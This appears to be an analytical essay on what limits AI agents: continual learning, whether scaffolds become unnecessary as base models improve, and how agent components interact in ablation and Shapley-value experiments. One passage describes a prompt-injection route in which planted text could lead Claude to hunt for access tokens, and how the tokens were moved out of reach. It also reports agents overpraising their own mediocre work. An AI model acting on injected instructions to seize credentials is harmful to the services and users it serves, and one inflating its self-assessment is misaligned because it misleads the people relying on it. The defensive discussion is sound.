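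A second application confirms how much the zero matters. Fourati used 17 public benchmarks, none of which tests learning over days or weeks, and gave Gemini 3 Pro an overall score of 67%. Its plain average is about 72%, so the penalty is small. Fourati cautions that such a score covers only the abilities the benchmarks test.

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. When Fourati combines subskills with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% because one subskill scored zero, and its score for auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing. People have gaps like this too. A deaf mathematician has general intelligence but would score close to zero on the hearing tests, and therefore on any strict version of the measure.

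Fourati supported the 24% score for GPT-5 by noting that it was closer than the 58% score to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on them. By July 2026 its successor, GPT-5.6, was scoring above 90%, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026). A model can solve these puzzles within a single session, so they were never a good test of whether missing long-term memory holds a system back.

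Another proposal keeps the average but changes the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a system that can't retain anything is missing "something constitutive" and that equal weights hide this. Yet the paper's illustrative weights, based largely on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in humans, give memory storage only 7%. GPT-5 would score about 64% with those weights, higher than with equal weights. A weighted average still doesn't model bottlenecks, because a given score on one ability adds the same amount to the total regardless of the other scores. Reynolds also describes a more direct test, which is to degrade one ability and measure how much the others suffer.

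### The dispute over learning on the job

People were already arguing publicly about memory storage when the scores came out. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated them five out of ten. Patel was bothered less by the rating than by the models' failure to improve with feedback. Human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what worked. A model could pick up Patel's preferences partway through an essay, but it lost them when the session ended.

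Patel thought written instructions were a poor substitute for learning through practice. Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does, and expected the value of these systems to jump suddenly once that happened, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they had learned. The product rule also predicts a jump when the one weak factor in an otherwise strong system improves.

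Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on the Dwarkesh Podcast that November. He also described a broader weakness, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 account of the dispute, quotes him as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thought companies could get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale up their systems.

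Google's Nested Learning is a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. It aims to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made the model forget a little less. Liu said a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

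Some of the best objections to Patel came from readers of the essay. One doubted that learning was the main limit on most useful tasks. This reader wrote that in software engineering, models couldn't yet match a person given three hours, usually because they were bad agents or got confused. Another, who had worked on the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028 and expected AI systems that could automate coding to speed up AI research, including research on learning. In that case the strong parts would help improve the weak one, a form of dynamic compounding.

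During 2026 the argument shifted from whether companies could solve continual learning to whether they needed to. A segment of Amodei's February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast dealt with that question. In June, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel described the companies' bet that training on millions of tasks with checkable answers would produce models that learn extremely well within the context window. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a large enough window might hold those six months. Patel still thought that lasting lessons had to be stored in the weights, because a store of everything a model has seen can't grow forever. It also seemed wasteful to him that companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users while the models learn almost nothing from the work.

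By the autumn Douglas's prediction had not come true. In August Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* still described continual learning as a huge missing capability, which developers were making up for with elaborate scaffolds and large collections of text files. For example, Claude, using its memory system, would end an answer about fruit flies by explaining its relevance to the user's job search. Sequoia Capital's October podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presented Oak Lab, a new company whose founders want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Cursor retrains its model every few hours, but this is only a partial exception because the company does the retraining, not the agent.

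So Patel was right, or very nearly right, that the problem would outlast 2026, but the claim that it would hold back everything else was much less accurate.

### Open problems solved without long-term memory

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). On October 6 OpenAI posted manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model behind them had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem of analysis since 1991. OpenAI described the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific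 understanding* (2026).

If a system's ability equalled the minimum of its ten scores, a model that scored zero for memory storage would have no ability. It would rank level with GPT-4 however much its other scores improved. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score the models that produced these proofs, so we can't say exactly how weak their long-term memory was. But a system working from a single prompt, with no earlier sessions to draw on, still made progress on hundreds of problems. The strict minimum is therefore wrong as a general rule about what AI systems can do.

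A defender could reply that the engine analogy concerns general intelligence, which no single field can demonstrate. That is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the weakest part limits everything. What survives is that a part limits the tasks that need it. If $T$ is the set of parts that a task uses, and all of them must work, then

$$P_T = \prod_{i \in T} q_i$$

The five-stage agent succeeds 66% of the time on a task that never uses the weak stage, but 20% of the time on a task that needs all five stages.

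Mathematics requires little long-term memory. The statement of a problem is short and complete, the background is in the published literature the model was trained on, and many attempts fit in one context window. Failed attempts also do little harm, because a computer can often check the proofs. The October model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it received, a rate that would be hopeless for an employee but is excellent under these conditions.

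Patel's June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives a related reason why mathematics and coding have advanced so fast. They are "grindable", meaning that a company can run thousands of attempts at the same task from an identical starting point and train on the ones that succeed. Nobody can do this with a court case or a new business, because the outcome takes months or years and no one can replay the same events to find out which decision mattered. An agent doing such work has to learn from a few experiences as they happen, so weak memory that did no harm in mathematics could severely limit the agent here.

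Alberto found a similar contrast within a single model. OpenAI's models could refute an Erdős conjecture, yet GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must learn by trial and error. People reliably score above 90%. The weakness shrank quickly, though. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, released about three months before GPT-5.6, and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken GPT-5.6. In September, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reported that Astra used a special memory harness to learn during its runs but kept nothing after each run ended. The harness, which was added outside the base model, eased the limit during a game but did not provide the lasting memory that Patel wants.

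How much a weak stage lowers overall success depends on how many tasks need it. If half of the five-stage agent's tasks need the weak stage, the agent succeeds on 43% of all its tasks, and raising that stage to 0.9 increases this to 62%. If only a tenth of its tasks need it, the same upgrade raises overall success from 61% to 65%. People also tend to give agents the jobs that agents can already do, so a missing ability can have little visible effect for years while keeping agents out of most of the jobs that require it. Benchmarks can also hide a missing ability, since an agent can't benefit from last week's work in a one-hour task that starts from a clean session.

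## The case that better base models make separate parts unnecessary

A weak part stops being a bottleneck if the next base model can do that part's job itself. Some researchers expect this to happen to most of an agent's parts. In their view, engineers wrote planning and checking code because early models planned and checked badly, and training is now building both abilities into the models themselves.

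### Scaffolds as crutches

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, said in a June 2025 interview (*Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*) on the Latent Space podcast that "the ideal harness is no harness". He expected existing harnesses to be "washed away by scale".

Brown argued from recent history. Engineers had built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before they answer, later did the same work from a single question, and Brown thought the extra code often made them worse. He expected the scaffolds developers were then building around reasoning models to become unnecessary too, and advised against spending six months on one.

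Sang, Xiao and colleagues put the idea formally in *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent research. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the behaviour of a base model with weights $\theta$. In an older agent, handwritten code $f$ shapes that behaviour into an action, $a = f(\pi_\theta)$. In what they call a model-native agent, the agent's behaviour is $\pi_\theta$ itself. They expected scaffolding frameworks to remain important until about 2027. Even then, they expected some code to remain outside the model, but to provide services such as identity checks, privacy controls and communication between agents instead of making up for the model's weaknesses.

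### How training replaces a plan-and-check loop

In a handwritten loop, the engineer decides when the base model plans, acts, checks its work and tries again. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn when to do each of these. The model attempts many problems, earns a reward for each correct answer, and has its weights adjusted to make the successful attempts more likely. The text it writes before answering is its chain of thought. For a problem $q$, a chain of thought $R$ and an answer $a$,

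$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_R P(R \mid q)\,P(a \mid R, q)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to reason in a particular way, and the second is how likely that reasoning is to lead to the answer. Training can improve both.

Suppose the model attempts one problem 16 times. It happens to check its work in eight attempts, and six of those succeed, compared with two of the other eight. A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the group's average, which here is 50%. The attempts with a check succeed 25 percentage points more often than average and the others 25 points less often, so the update makes checking more likely without anyone having to label it as useful. The same process can reward splitting a problem into smaller ones or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

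The method is limited to problems that the model solves only some of the time and whose answers can be marked reliably. Under right-or-wrong rewards, a group of attempts teaches the model nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail, as Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*.

DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model began to verify its work and reconsider its approach without being instructed to.

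### A programming contest with and without the pipeline

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the clearest example of training overtaking a handwritten loop. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The system sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs written by the model, grouped the programs whose outputs matched and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem and scored 213 points out of 600. Choosing those 50 at random would have scored about 156.

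With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. It could already write good enough programs but couldn't identify them, so checking was its weak part.

OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems without the pipeline, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two outputs, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

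However, o3 had received much more training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI reported no score for o3 with the old pipeline, which might still have improved its results. o3 also still used a small scaffold, which sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

Researchers soon applied handwritten loops to the same contest again. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used sampling, grouping and ranking to bring OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Ficek and colleagues then measured the gain from training a model and the further gain from adding a loop. Training raised a small Nvidia model's score on those problems from 130 points to 291. The score rose to 468, above the gold threshold of 438, when they added a loop that submitted ten programs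 at a time, read the grader's scores and tried again.

A much larger model gained more from this loop than the small one did, though it should have gained less if better models made such loops redundant. Between the first round and the fifth, the larger model improved by 158 points and the small one by 108, although the larger model started slightly behind. The grader's scores gave both models information that their weights could not contain, and the larger model seems to have made better use of it. In another contest, where the grader returned only "right" or "wrong", each model gained less than one problem out of 12.

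Much of the loop's benefit may come from having many graded attempts. With no feedback between attempts, the two models scored 461 and 505 points when the best results from 200 graded programs per problem were counted, close to the loop's scores with 50 submissions. A version specialised for the 2026 contest scored 535 under the contestants' time and submission limits, while the best human scored 498.

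Herd concedes much of this argument. He says that reinforcement learning on chains of thought largely covers executive function for tasks with a verifiable correct answer. For other tasks, he expects agents to need to learn more like people do, by noticing that a strategy worked and deliberately using it again.

### What Anthropic removed from its scaffold

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Prithvi Rajasekaran, Anthropic, 2026) describes how a scaffold for building web applications changed over two model upgrades.

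| Function | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent | Essential | Removed | Removed |
| Building one feature at a time | Used | Used | Removed |
| Planner | Split up the user's specification | Wrote the specification | Wrote the specification |
| Separate evaluator | Not used | Checked each feature | Checked the finished build |

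The context resets were needed because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so the resets became "dead weight", as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* puts it. Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without having the work divided up for it.

Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the model started building immediately and produced a less complete application. The evaluator, a second agent that clicked through the running program, also still found real faults. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button didn't capture any sound. The evaluator was a waste of money on tasks the model already did reliably, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability. Rajasekaran concluded that as models improve, different scaffolds become useful, but the range of useful scaffolds doesn't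 shrink.

This is one developer's judgement of a few applications, without scores, but it fits Herd's boundary between verifiable and other tasks. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Separating the evaluator from the builder made this easier to correct, but the evaluator still needed several rounds of new instructions before it stopped dismissing its own criticisms.

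### What the weights can't contain

Suppose an agent tries one of four database settings on Monday and it fails, and a new session on Tuesday needs to know which setting that was. If all four are equally likely given everything the new session can see, no model, however capable, can name the failed setting more than 25% of the time. A one-line note from Monday's session would supply the answer. Retraining could later put the event into the weights, but something would have to record it first.

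Brown accepts a version of this point. If a model has no web access and didn't learn someone's date of birth in training, reasoning for longer won't help it answer. He also said that developers' own data often wouldn't be built into the model, and he thought they would do better to train a model on that data than to build a scaffold.

Permissions stay outside the model for a different reason: they have to hold even when the model makes a mistake. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens for other services. An attacker who slipped instructions into text that Claude read only had to persuade Claude to look for the tokens. Anthropic moved the tokens to places that the code can't reach. It could instead have restricted what each token allowed, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't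 do with a limited token, and such assumptions become less safe as models improve.

Training can still teach a model to use these outside resources better. One proposal, prosaic continual learning, relies on such training to let agents learn on the job while their weights stay fixed. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window, plus longer documentation that it can open when needed. Current models do this poorly because they have trouble judging what a fresh copy of themselves won't know. Developers could train the skill by giving the notes to later copies, rewarding the model when those copies do well and penalising long notes.

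By the proposal's rough calculation, a window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task, has room for 500,000 tokens of notes. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each would fill that space in 50 days. By then a newer model might be available to compress the notes and continue. This partly answers Patel's objection that a store can't grow forever, but it is a sketch with no experiment behind it. Devoto and colleagues did find that two models used the same memory commands very differently, which supports the idea that the skill depends on the base model.

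Anthropic still develops memory as a separate part. Its engineering page describes a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its stored memories and correct mistakes in them.

### Changing the model or changing the scaffold

Researchers can separate gains due to the base model from gains due to the scaffold by running several models under several scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026) did this in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* with two models, three scaffolds and 50 command-line tasks.

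| Scaffold | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 38% | 48% |
| OpenCode | 46% | 50% |
| OpenHands | 46% | 50% |

Switching the scaffold from Goose to OpenCode added 8 points for MiniMax, the weaker model, but only 2 for the stronger one. Starting from MiniMax with Goose, changing only the model added 10 points, and changing both the model and the scaffold added 12. The combined gain is 6 points less than the sum of the separate gains (an interaction of −6), as we would expect if the stronger model already handled some of what the scaffold does. But 6 points is only three tasks, and most of the differences between scaffolds were too small to distinguish from chance.

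*MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a way to summarise a whole table like this one. It splits the variation in scores between the model, the scaffold, their interaction and the noise between repeated runs. Without the noise term, the score of model $m$ under scaffold $h$ is

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$ are the average effects of the model and the scaffold, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever the particular pairing adds or takes away. Applied to Vats and Golev's six scores, this attributes about 54% of the variation to the model, 34% to the scaffold and 12% to the interaction. They ran each combination once, so some of this is noise.

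The scaffold matters less in larger comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded and the choice of scaffold 0.3%, while differences between tasks explained 32%. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, offered only a command line, while the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The added tools made little difference to success for two of the models, but the third, Inkling, did 6 to 8 points worse under one of the scaffolds that had them.

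*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern on 65 tasks of making software run faster. The best model beat the worst by 12.7 points, while the best scaffold led the others by about 3 points, a lead that could have been due to chance.

The scaffold has a much clearer effect on token use. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two may count tokens differently. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one model used twice as many tokens per solved task under mini-SWE-agent as under another scaffold.

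A poorly matched scaffold can evidently still lower a good model's score sharply, even if the best coding scaffolds now perform about equally well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one scaffold and 34% under another. GPT-5 also lost 34 points, and o4-mini lost nearly 48. These drops seem to come from a poor match, since one scaffold was built for coding and the other for general tasks.

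Training can create such mismatches. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, notes that developers may have tuned a model to particular conventions for using tools, so a scaffold can suit it badly from the start. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed four more of 15 customer-service tasks with its built-in format for calling tools than with an older text format. Repeating a run could change the result by about two tasks, so this is only weak support.

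### Two tests of the same scaffold under different models

In *Meta-Agent*, Xu and Tai (2026) built a system that designs a team of agents for each task, with checks at every stage. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 82.7% on six tests of coding, mathematics and reading. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout and kept the rest of the system fixed, the average rose to 87.9%.

That gain of 5.2 points is smaller than the scaffold's contribution, since GPT-4o-mini averaged only 72.8% without it. But this doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models, because several tests left little room for improvement and Xu and Tai ran everything only once. With the scaffold, GPT-4o-mini already scored 96% on one coding test. On mathematics, where there was more room, the new model added 14 points.

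The missing measurement is Sonnet 4.6 without the scaffold. If it scores $s$ on its own, the interaction is

$$I = (87.9 - 72.8) - (82.7 - 72.8) - (s - 72.8) = 78.0 - s$$

Better models and this scaffold would reinforce each other only if $s$ were below 78%. If $s$ were between 78% and 87.9%, the scaffold would still help the new model, but less than it helped the old one. If $s$ were above 87.9%, the scaffold would make the new model perform worse.

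*It's Not the Size* (Cho, 2026) tested small models with and without a scaffold that planned, acted, checked and retried. With the scaffold, Gemma4 E2B completed 20 of 24 tasks, up from 16. Three of the four extra successes were tasks that had originally timed out, so the scaffold helped mainly by retrying. Three other tasks needed a web search, which only the scaffold could request, and it failed all three because the search service rejected the requests.

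On the other 21 tasks, Qwen3.5 2B solved 20 without the scaffold and only 18 with it, because the retry loop kept producing answers with incomplete citations. This fits the absorption view, which predicts that a scaffold helps a model that struggles and hinders one that doesn't. But Qwen could have gained at most one task. One person scored all the answers, from a single run of each task, so a difference of two tasks is weak evidence. Other experiments suggest that this interference fades in stronger models.

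### What remains to be built separately

Better base models are most likely to make separate parts for planning and self-checking unnecessary when the information needed is already in the context window and training can reward correct answers. They are less likely to do so in design and other work without a clear standard, where Anthropic still found a separate planner and evaluator useful. A check that runs a test or consults a grader brings in new information, so it would help even a model that reasoned perfectly. Tools and episodic memory also bring in new information. Training can teach a model to use them, but it can't supply the information they provide or replace permissions.

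This weakens one of Herd's original premises. Individuals and small companies can improve a planning script cheaply, but once planning is built into a model's weights, most improvements have to wait for a laboratory to train a new model. Planning and checking may still strengthen each other inside that model, but nobody can test this by upgrading one while holding the other fixed. For the parts that stay outside, the most promising synergy is with the base model itself. In the programming contest, for example, the larger model gained more from the same feedback.

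## What happens when parts are added or upgraded one at a time

Most experiments on agents change only one part. A few have tested every combination of parts, and only their results can reliably show whether the parts reinforce one another, one part limits the gains from the others, or the gains simply add up.

### What a one-at-a-time test misses

Let $v(S)$ be the score of an agent that has the set of parts $S$, and $v(\varnothing)$ its score with none of them. In this notation, the interaction between parts A and B is

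$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

A negative interaction may only mean that the two parts do some of the same work. Interference is the worse case in which adding a part to a working agent lowers its score, so that $v(AB)$ is below $v(A)$.

An ablation removes one part from the complete agent and measures the loss. The earlier agent completes 40% of its tasks, 46% with a better memory, 44% with better planning and 55% with both. Removing the memory upgrade from the agent with both lowers the completion rate by 11 points, and removing the planning upgrade lowers it by 9. These losses total 20 points, although the two upgrades together added only 15, because both losses include the 5-point interaction. Adding each upgrade alone to the original agent leaves the interaction out.

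Ablation tests, which remove one part at a time, are more misleading when parts overlap. Suppose an agent has two checking steps, either of which raises its score from 40% to 55%, and having both is no better than having one. Removing either step leaves the score at 55%, so an engineer relying on the ablation might delete both and lose 15 points.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit more fairly. Imagine adding the parts one by one in every possible order and averaging the gain at the moment part $i$ goes in:

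$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ parts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. The values always add up to the total gain. In the example, each part gets its separate gain plus half the interaction, which comes to 8.5 points for memory and 6.5 for planning. A Shapley value therefore can't show whether a part works alone or only in combination with others, so researchers need the interactions as well.

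Testing every combination of five parts takes 32 versions of the agent, compared with six for an ablation, and ten parts take 1,024. The extra versions reduce noise, which is a serious problem because an interaction is calculated from four scores, each with its own random error. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, distinguishing a 5-point interaction from chance takes roughly 1,600 tasks per version if the runs are independent. With five parts, a researcher can measure the same interaction under all eight combinations of the other three and average the results, which cuts the random error by almost two thirds.

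Removing one agent at a time takes less computation than calculating Shapley values, and it sometimes works well enough. *Agent That Matters* reports that this method reliably approximated the Shapley values in hierarchical teams of agents. But even exact Shapley values wouldn't reveal the interactions.

### Five instructions in 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of planning, tools, memory, reflection and structured reasoning. Each part was a block of about 260 to 450 characters in the system prompt. The model was instructed to keep track of the facts it had confirmed in the memory block, and to set out the evidence, the gaps and the next step in the structured reasoning block. The tool block explained how to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer. The agent had at most four steps for each question.

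One test was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlaps with the correct answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the agent with only tools averaged 0.233 over ten runs of 100 questions, while the agent with all five parts averaged 0.177. The tools-only agent scored higher in eight of the ten runs.

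Liu also gives ten-run averages for nine other combinations that include tools. All nine scored below tools alone, though four of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Adding only memory to tools made little difference (0.227), but adding only reflection lowered the score to 0.193, a fairly clear case of interference.

The best combination was different on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The agent solved 43% of them with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, compared with 24% with all five parts and 22% with tools alone. Planning seems to account for most of the drop with all five parts, since the agent solved 42% with the other four.

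In the published GSM8K scores, adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result. These scores contradict Liu, who argues that an engineer who started with tools and added one part at a time would stop immediately because every single addition lowers the score.

The interference got weaker as the models got stronger. On HotpotQA, the best combination scored 32% higher than all five parts together with the 8B model, and 19% higher with the 70B version of Llama. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five parts scored 0.398, so the extra parts neither hurt nor helped. Only the 8B comparison used repeated runs, and the gap at 70B could be chance.

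### Does a stronger model turn interference into synergy?

Liu's scores from single runs on HotpotQA suggest that it does.

| Parts present | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 |

From these, the interaction between tools and reflection is

$$I_{8B} = 0.212 - 0.284 - 0.050 + 0.047 = -0.075$$

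$$I_{70B} = 0.441 - 0.369 - 0.079 + 0.101 = +0.094$$

The same calculation for tools with planning, with memory and with structured reasoning also gives a negative interaction at 8B and a positive one at 70B. The four reversals, including the one for reflection, are not independent, because each calculation subtracts the score for tools alone. At 8B that score came from a lucky run, 0.284 against a ten-run average of 0.233. Using the ten-run averages for tools alone and for tools with reflection shrinks the interaction between them to about −0.04. At 70B, tools alone scored lower than all but one of the 15 larger combinations that include tools. If that run was unlucky, it made each part paired with tools look more helpful than it was.

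Liu tested every combination of the parts, which allows a steadier estimate of the interaction between tools and reflection. Averaged over all eight combinations of the other three parts, the interaction is about +0.003 at 8B and +0.011 at 70B, both close to zero. The reversal may be real when planning, memory and structured reasoning are all absent, or it may be noise in a handful of scores. Only repeated runs at 70B could show which.

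An average near zero fits Liu's conclusion that the parts' effects are mostly additive. A statistical model in which each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores at 8B. Adding interactions between pairs of parts made its predictions worse for combinations left out of the fit.

That fit is less informative than it looks, because only the tool block told the agent how to submit an answer. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043. This difference accounts for about 86% of the variation in the 32 scores, so a model based only on whether the agent had the tool block would fit nearly as well as the full additive model. The difference also inflates the Shapley value of tools, which was +0.177, more than the 0.163 gained by adding all five parts. The Shapley values of reflection, memory and planning were +0.004, −0.016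 and −0.029. Liu acknowledges the problem with the tool block. The agent with no parts scored zero on GSM8K, probably more because it had not been told how to submit an answer than because it could not do the arithmetic.

The design also gave some parts little chance to help. The memory block stored nothing from one question to the next, and there was little to plan in four steps. The model could write only 256 tokens at each step, so an agent told to plan, list evidence and reflect may have reached that limit before it acted.

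Liu did not establish a cause. A control experiment replaced the parts with meaningless text of the same length, and the score fell to about 0.03. Liu takes this as evidence that prompt length isn't the cause. But agents without tools scored the same, so the meaningless text seems to have replaced the tool block too. A better control would have kept the tools and added the padding. Across three rewordings of the prompts, tools alone still beat all five parts together, but the margin ranged from 3% to 20%.

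### How one part gets in another's way

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes interference whose mechanism is easier to see. Claude Haiku 3.5 had five attempts at each of 51 database questions. After a failure, a stronger model could add notes to Haiku's prompt, either facts about the database or a reflection that set out a new plan.

In one example, the facts gave the name of the right table, but the reflection began with an instruction to list all the tables. The agent given both listed the tables in four of its five attempts, even though the remembered facts had made that part of the plan unnecessary. Across all the questions, agents skipped this step 77% of the time when they had only the facts, and 20% of the time when they also had the reflection.

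Agents with only the reflection solved 58.8% of the questions within five attempts, and agents with both notes solved 52.9%. The difference is three questions, so this is weak evidence that adding the second note lowers accuracy. The change in behaviour is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

Added parts have also hurt newer models. In tests of open-ended data analysis, *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) added a planning stage, a memory or a team of agents to a simple loop of reasoning and acting. These additions mostly lowered the scores, including those of GPT-5-mini, and some agents stopped work too early. *MADE* (2026) found that an agent using GPT-5.1 to search for new materials did better without a tool that scored candidate structures. The tool's rankings may have misled the agent. If so, the poor tool alone could explain the result.

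### Upgrading the model behind each part

Adding a new part is different from improving an existing one, and Herd's argument is mostly about improvement. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, tested upgrades with CapaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks in seven areas. Their agent uses separate model calls for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a weak model, Llama-3-8B, in all four parts, then scored all 16 combinations of keeping it or replacing it with another model in each part. They repeated this for nine models. The detailed scores discussed here come from the 2025 version of the work, and its models are now old.

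On 250 algebra problems, upgrades to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these results:

| Parts that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Planning | 18.4% |
| Planning and reflection | 21.2% |
| Planning and action | 63.2% |
| Planning, reasoning and action | 78.0% |
| All four | 84.4% |

The first step lowered the score from 21.6% to 18.4%, though the 2025 text calls it an improvement. The drop is eight problems, small enough to be chance, but a much better planner did not raise the score while Llama-3-8B still had to carry out the plan.

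The planning upgrade did help, on average, once at least one other part had moved to Claude. Its Shapley value, which averages its effect over all orders of upgrading, was +2.1 points. In a quarter of those orders planning is upgraded first and lowers the score by 3.2 points, so in the rest it must have raised the score by about 3.9 points on average. This modest synergy is what we would expect if a weak action part were a bottleneck that hid the benefit of better plans.

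Action had the largest Shapley value in algebra, 39.8 of the total 62.8 points. For the same model, reasoning had the largest value in tasks that required operating a computer through typed commands, with 45.8 of 59.8 points. The bottleneck therefore differs between tasks even when the agent's design stays the same. However, some of the credit for action may resemble the credit for tools in Liu's experiment. In mathematics, the action part does the calculations and produces the answer, so upgrading it lets the strong model do most of the problem, with the weak model's reasoning serving only as advice.

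A bigger model sometimes made an agent worse. When Llama 70B replaced Llama 8B in all four parts of a flight-booking agent, the success rate fell from 19.9% to 1.6%. Measured by Shapley values, the action part accounted for nearly all of the drop.

If separately improved parts strongly reinforced one another, an agent using the best available model for each part should clearly beat one using a single good model throughout. Yang and colleagues used the Shapley values to recommend such mixes of models. The last column of this table and the averages that follow are calculated from the results table in the 2025 version.

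| Task | Best single model | Recommended mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 37.50 | 43.31 | +5.81 |
| Navigation | 71.90 | 74.42 | +2.52 |
| Ticket ordering | 62.85 | 67.18 | +4.33 |
| Mathematics | 86.60 | 83.80 | −2.80 |
| Theorem proving | 85.29 | 86.79 | +1.50 |
| Robot cooperation | 92.63 | 92.63 | 0 |
| Operating system | 60.78 | 60.78 | 0 |

The mixes gained about 1.6 points on average. They scored higher on four tasks, tied on two and scored lower on mathematics, but the 2025 version describes them as better on every task. The published abstract claims only that the recommendations "improve over strong single-model baselines".

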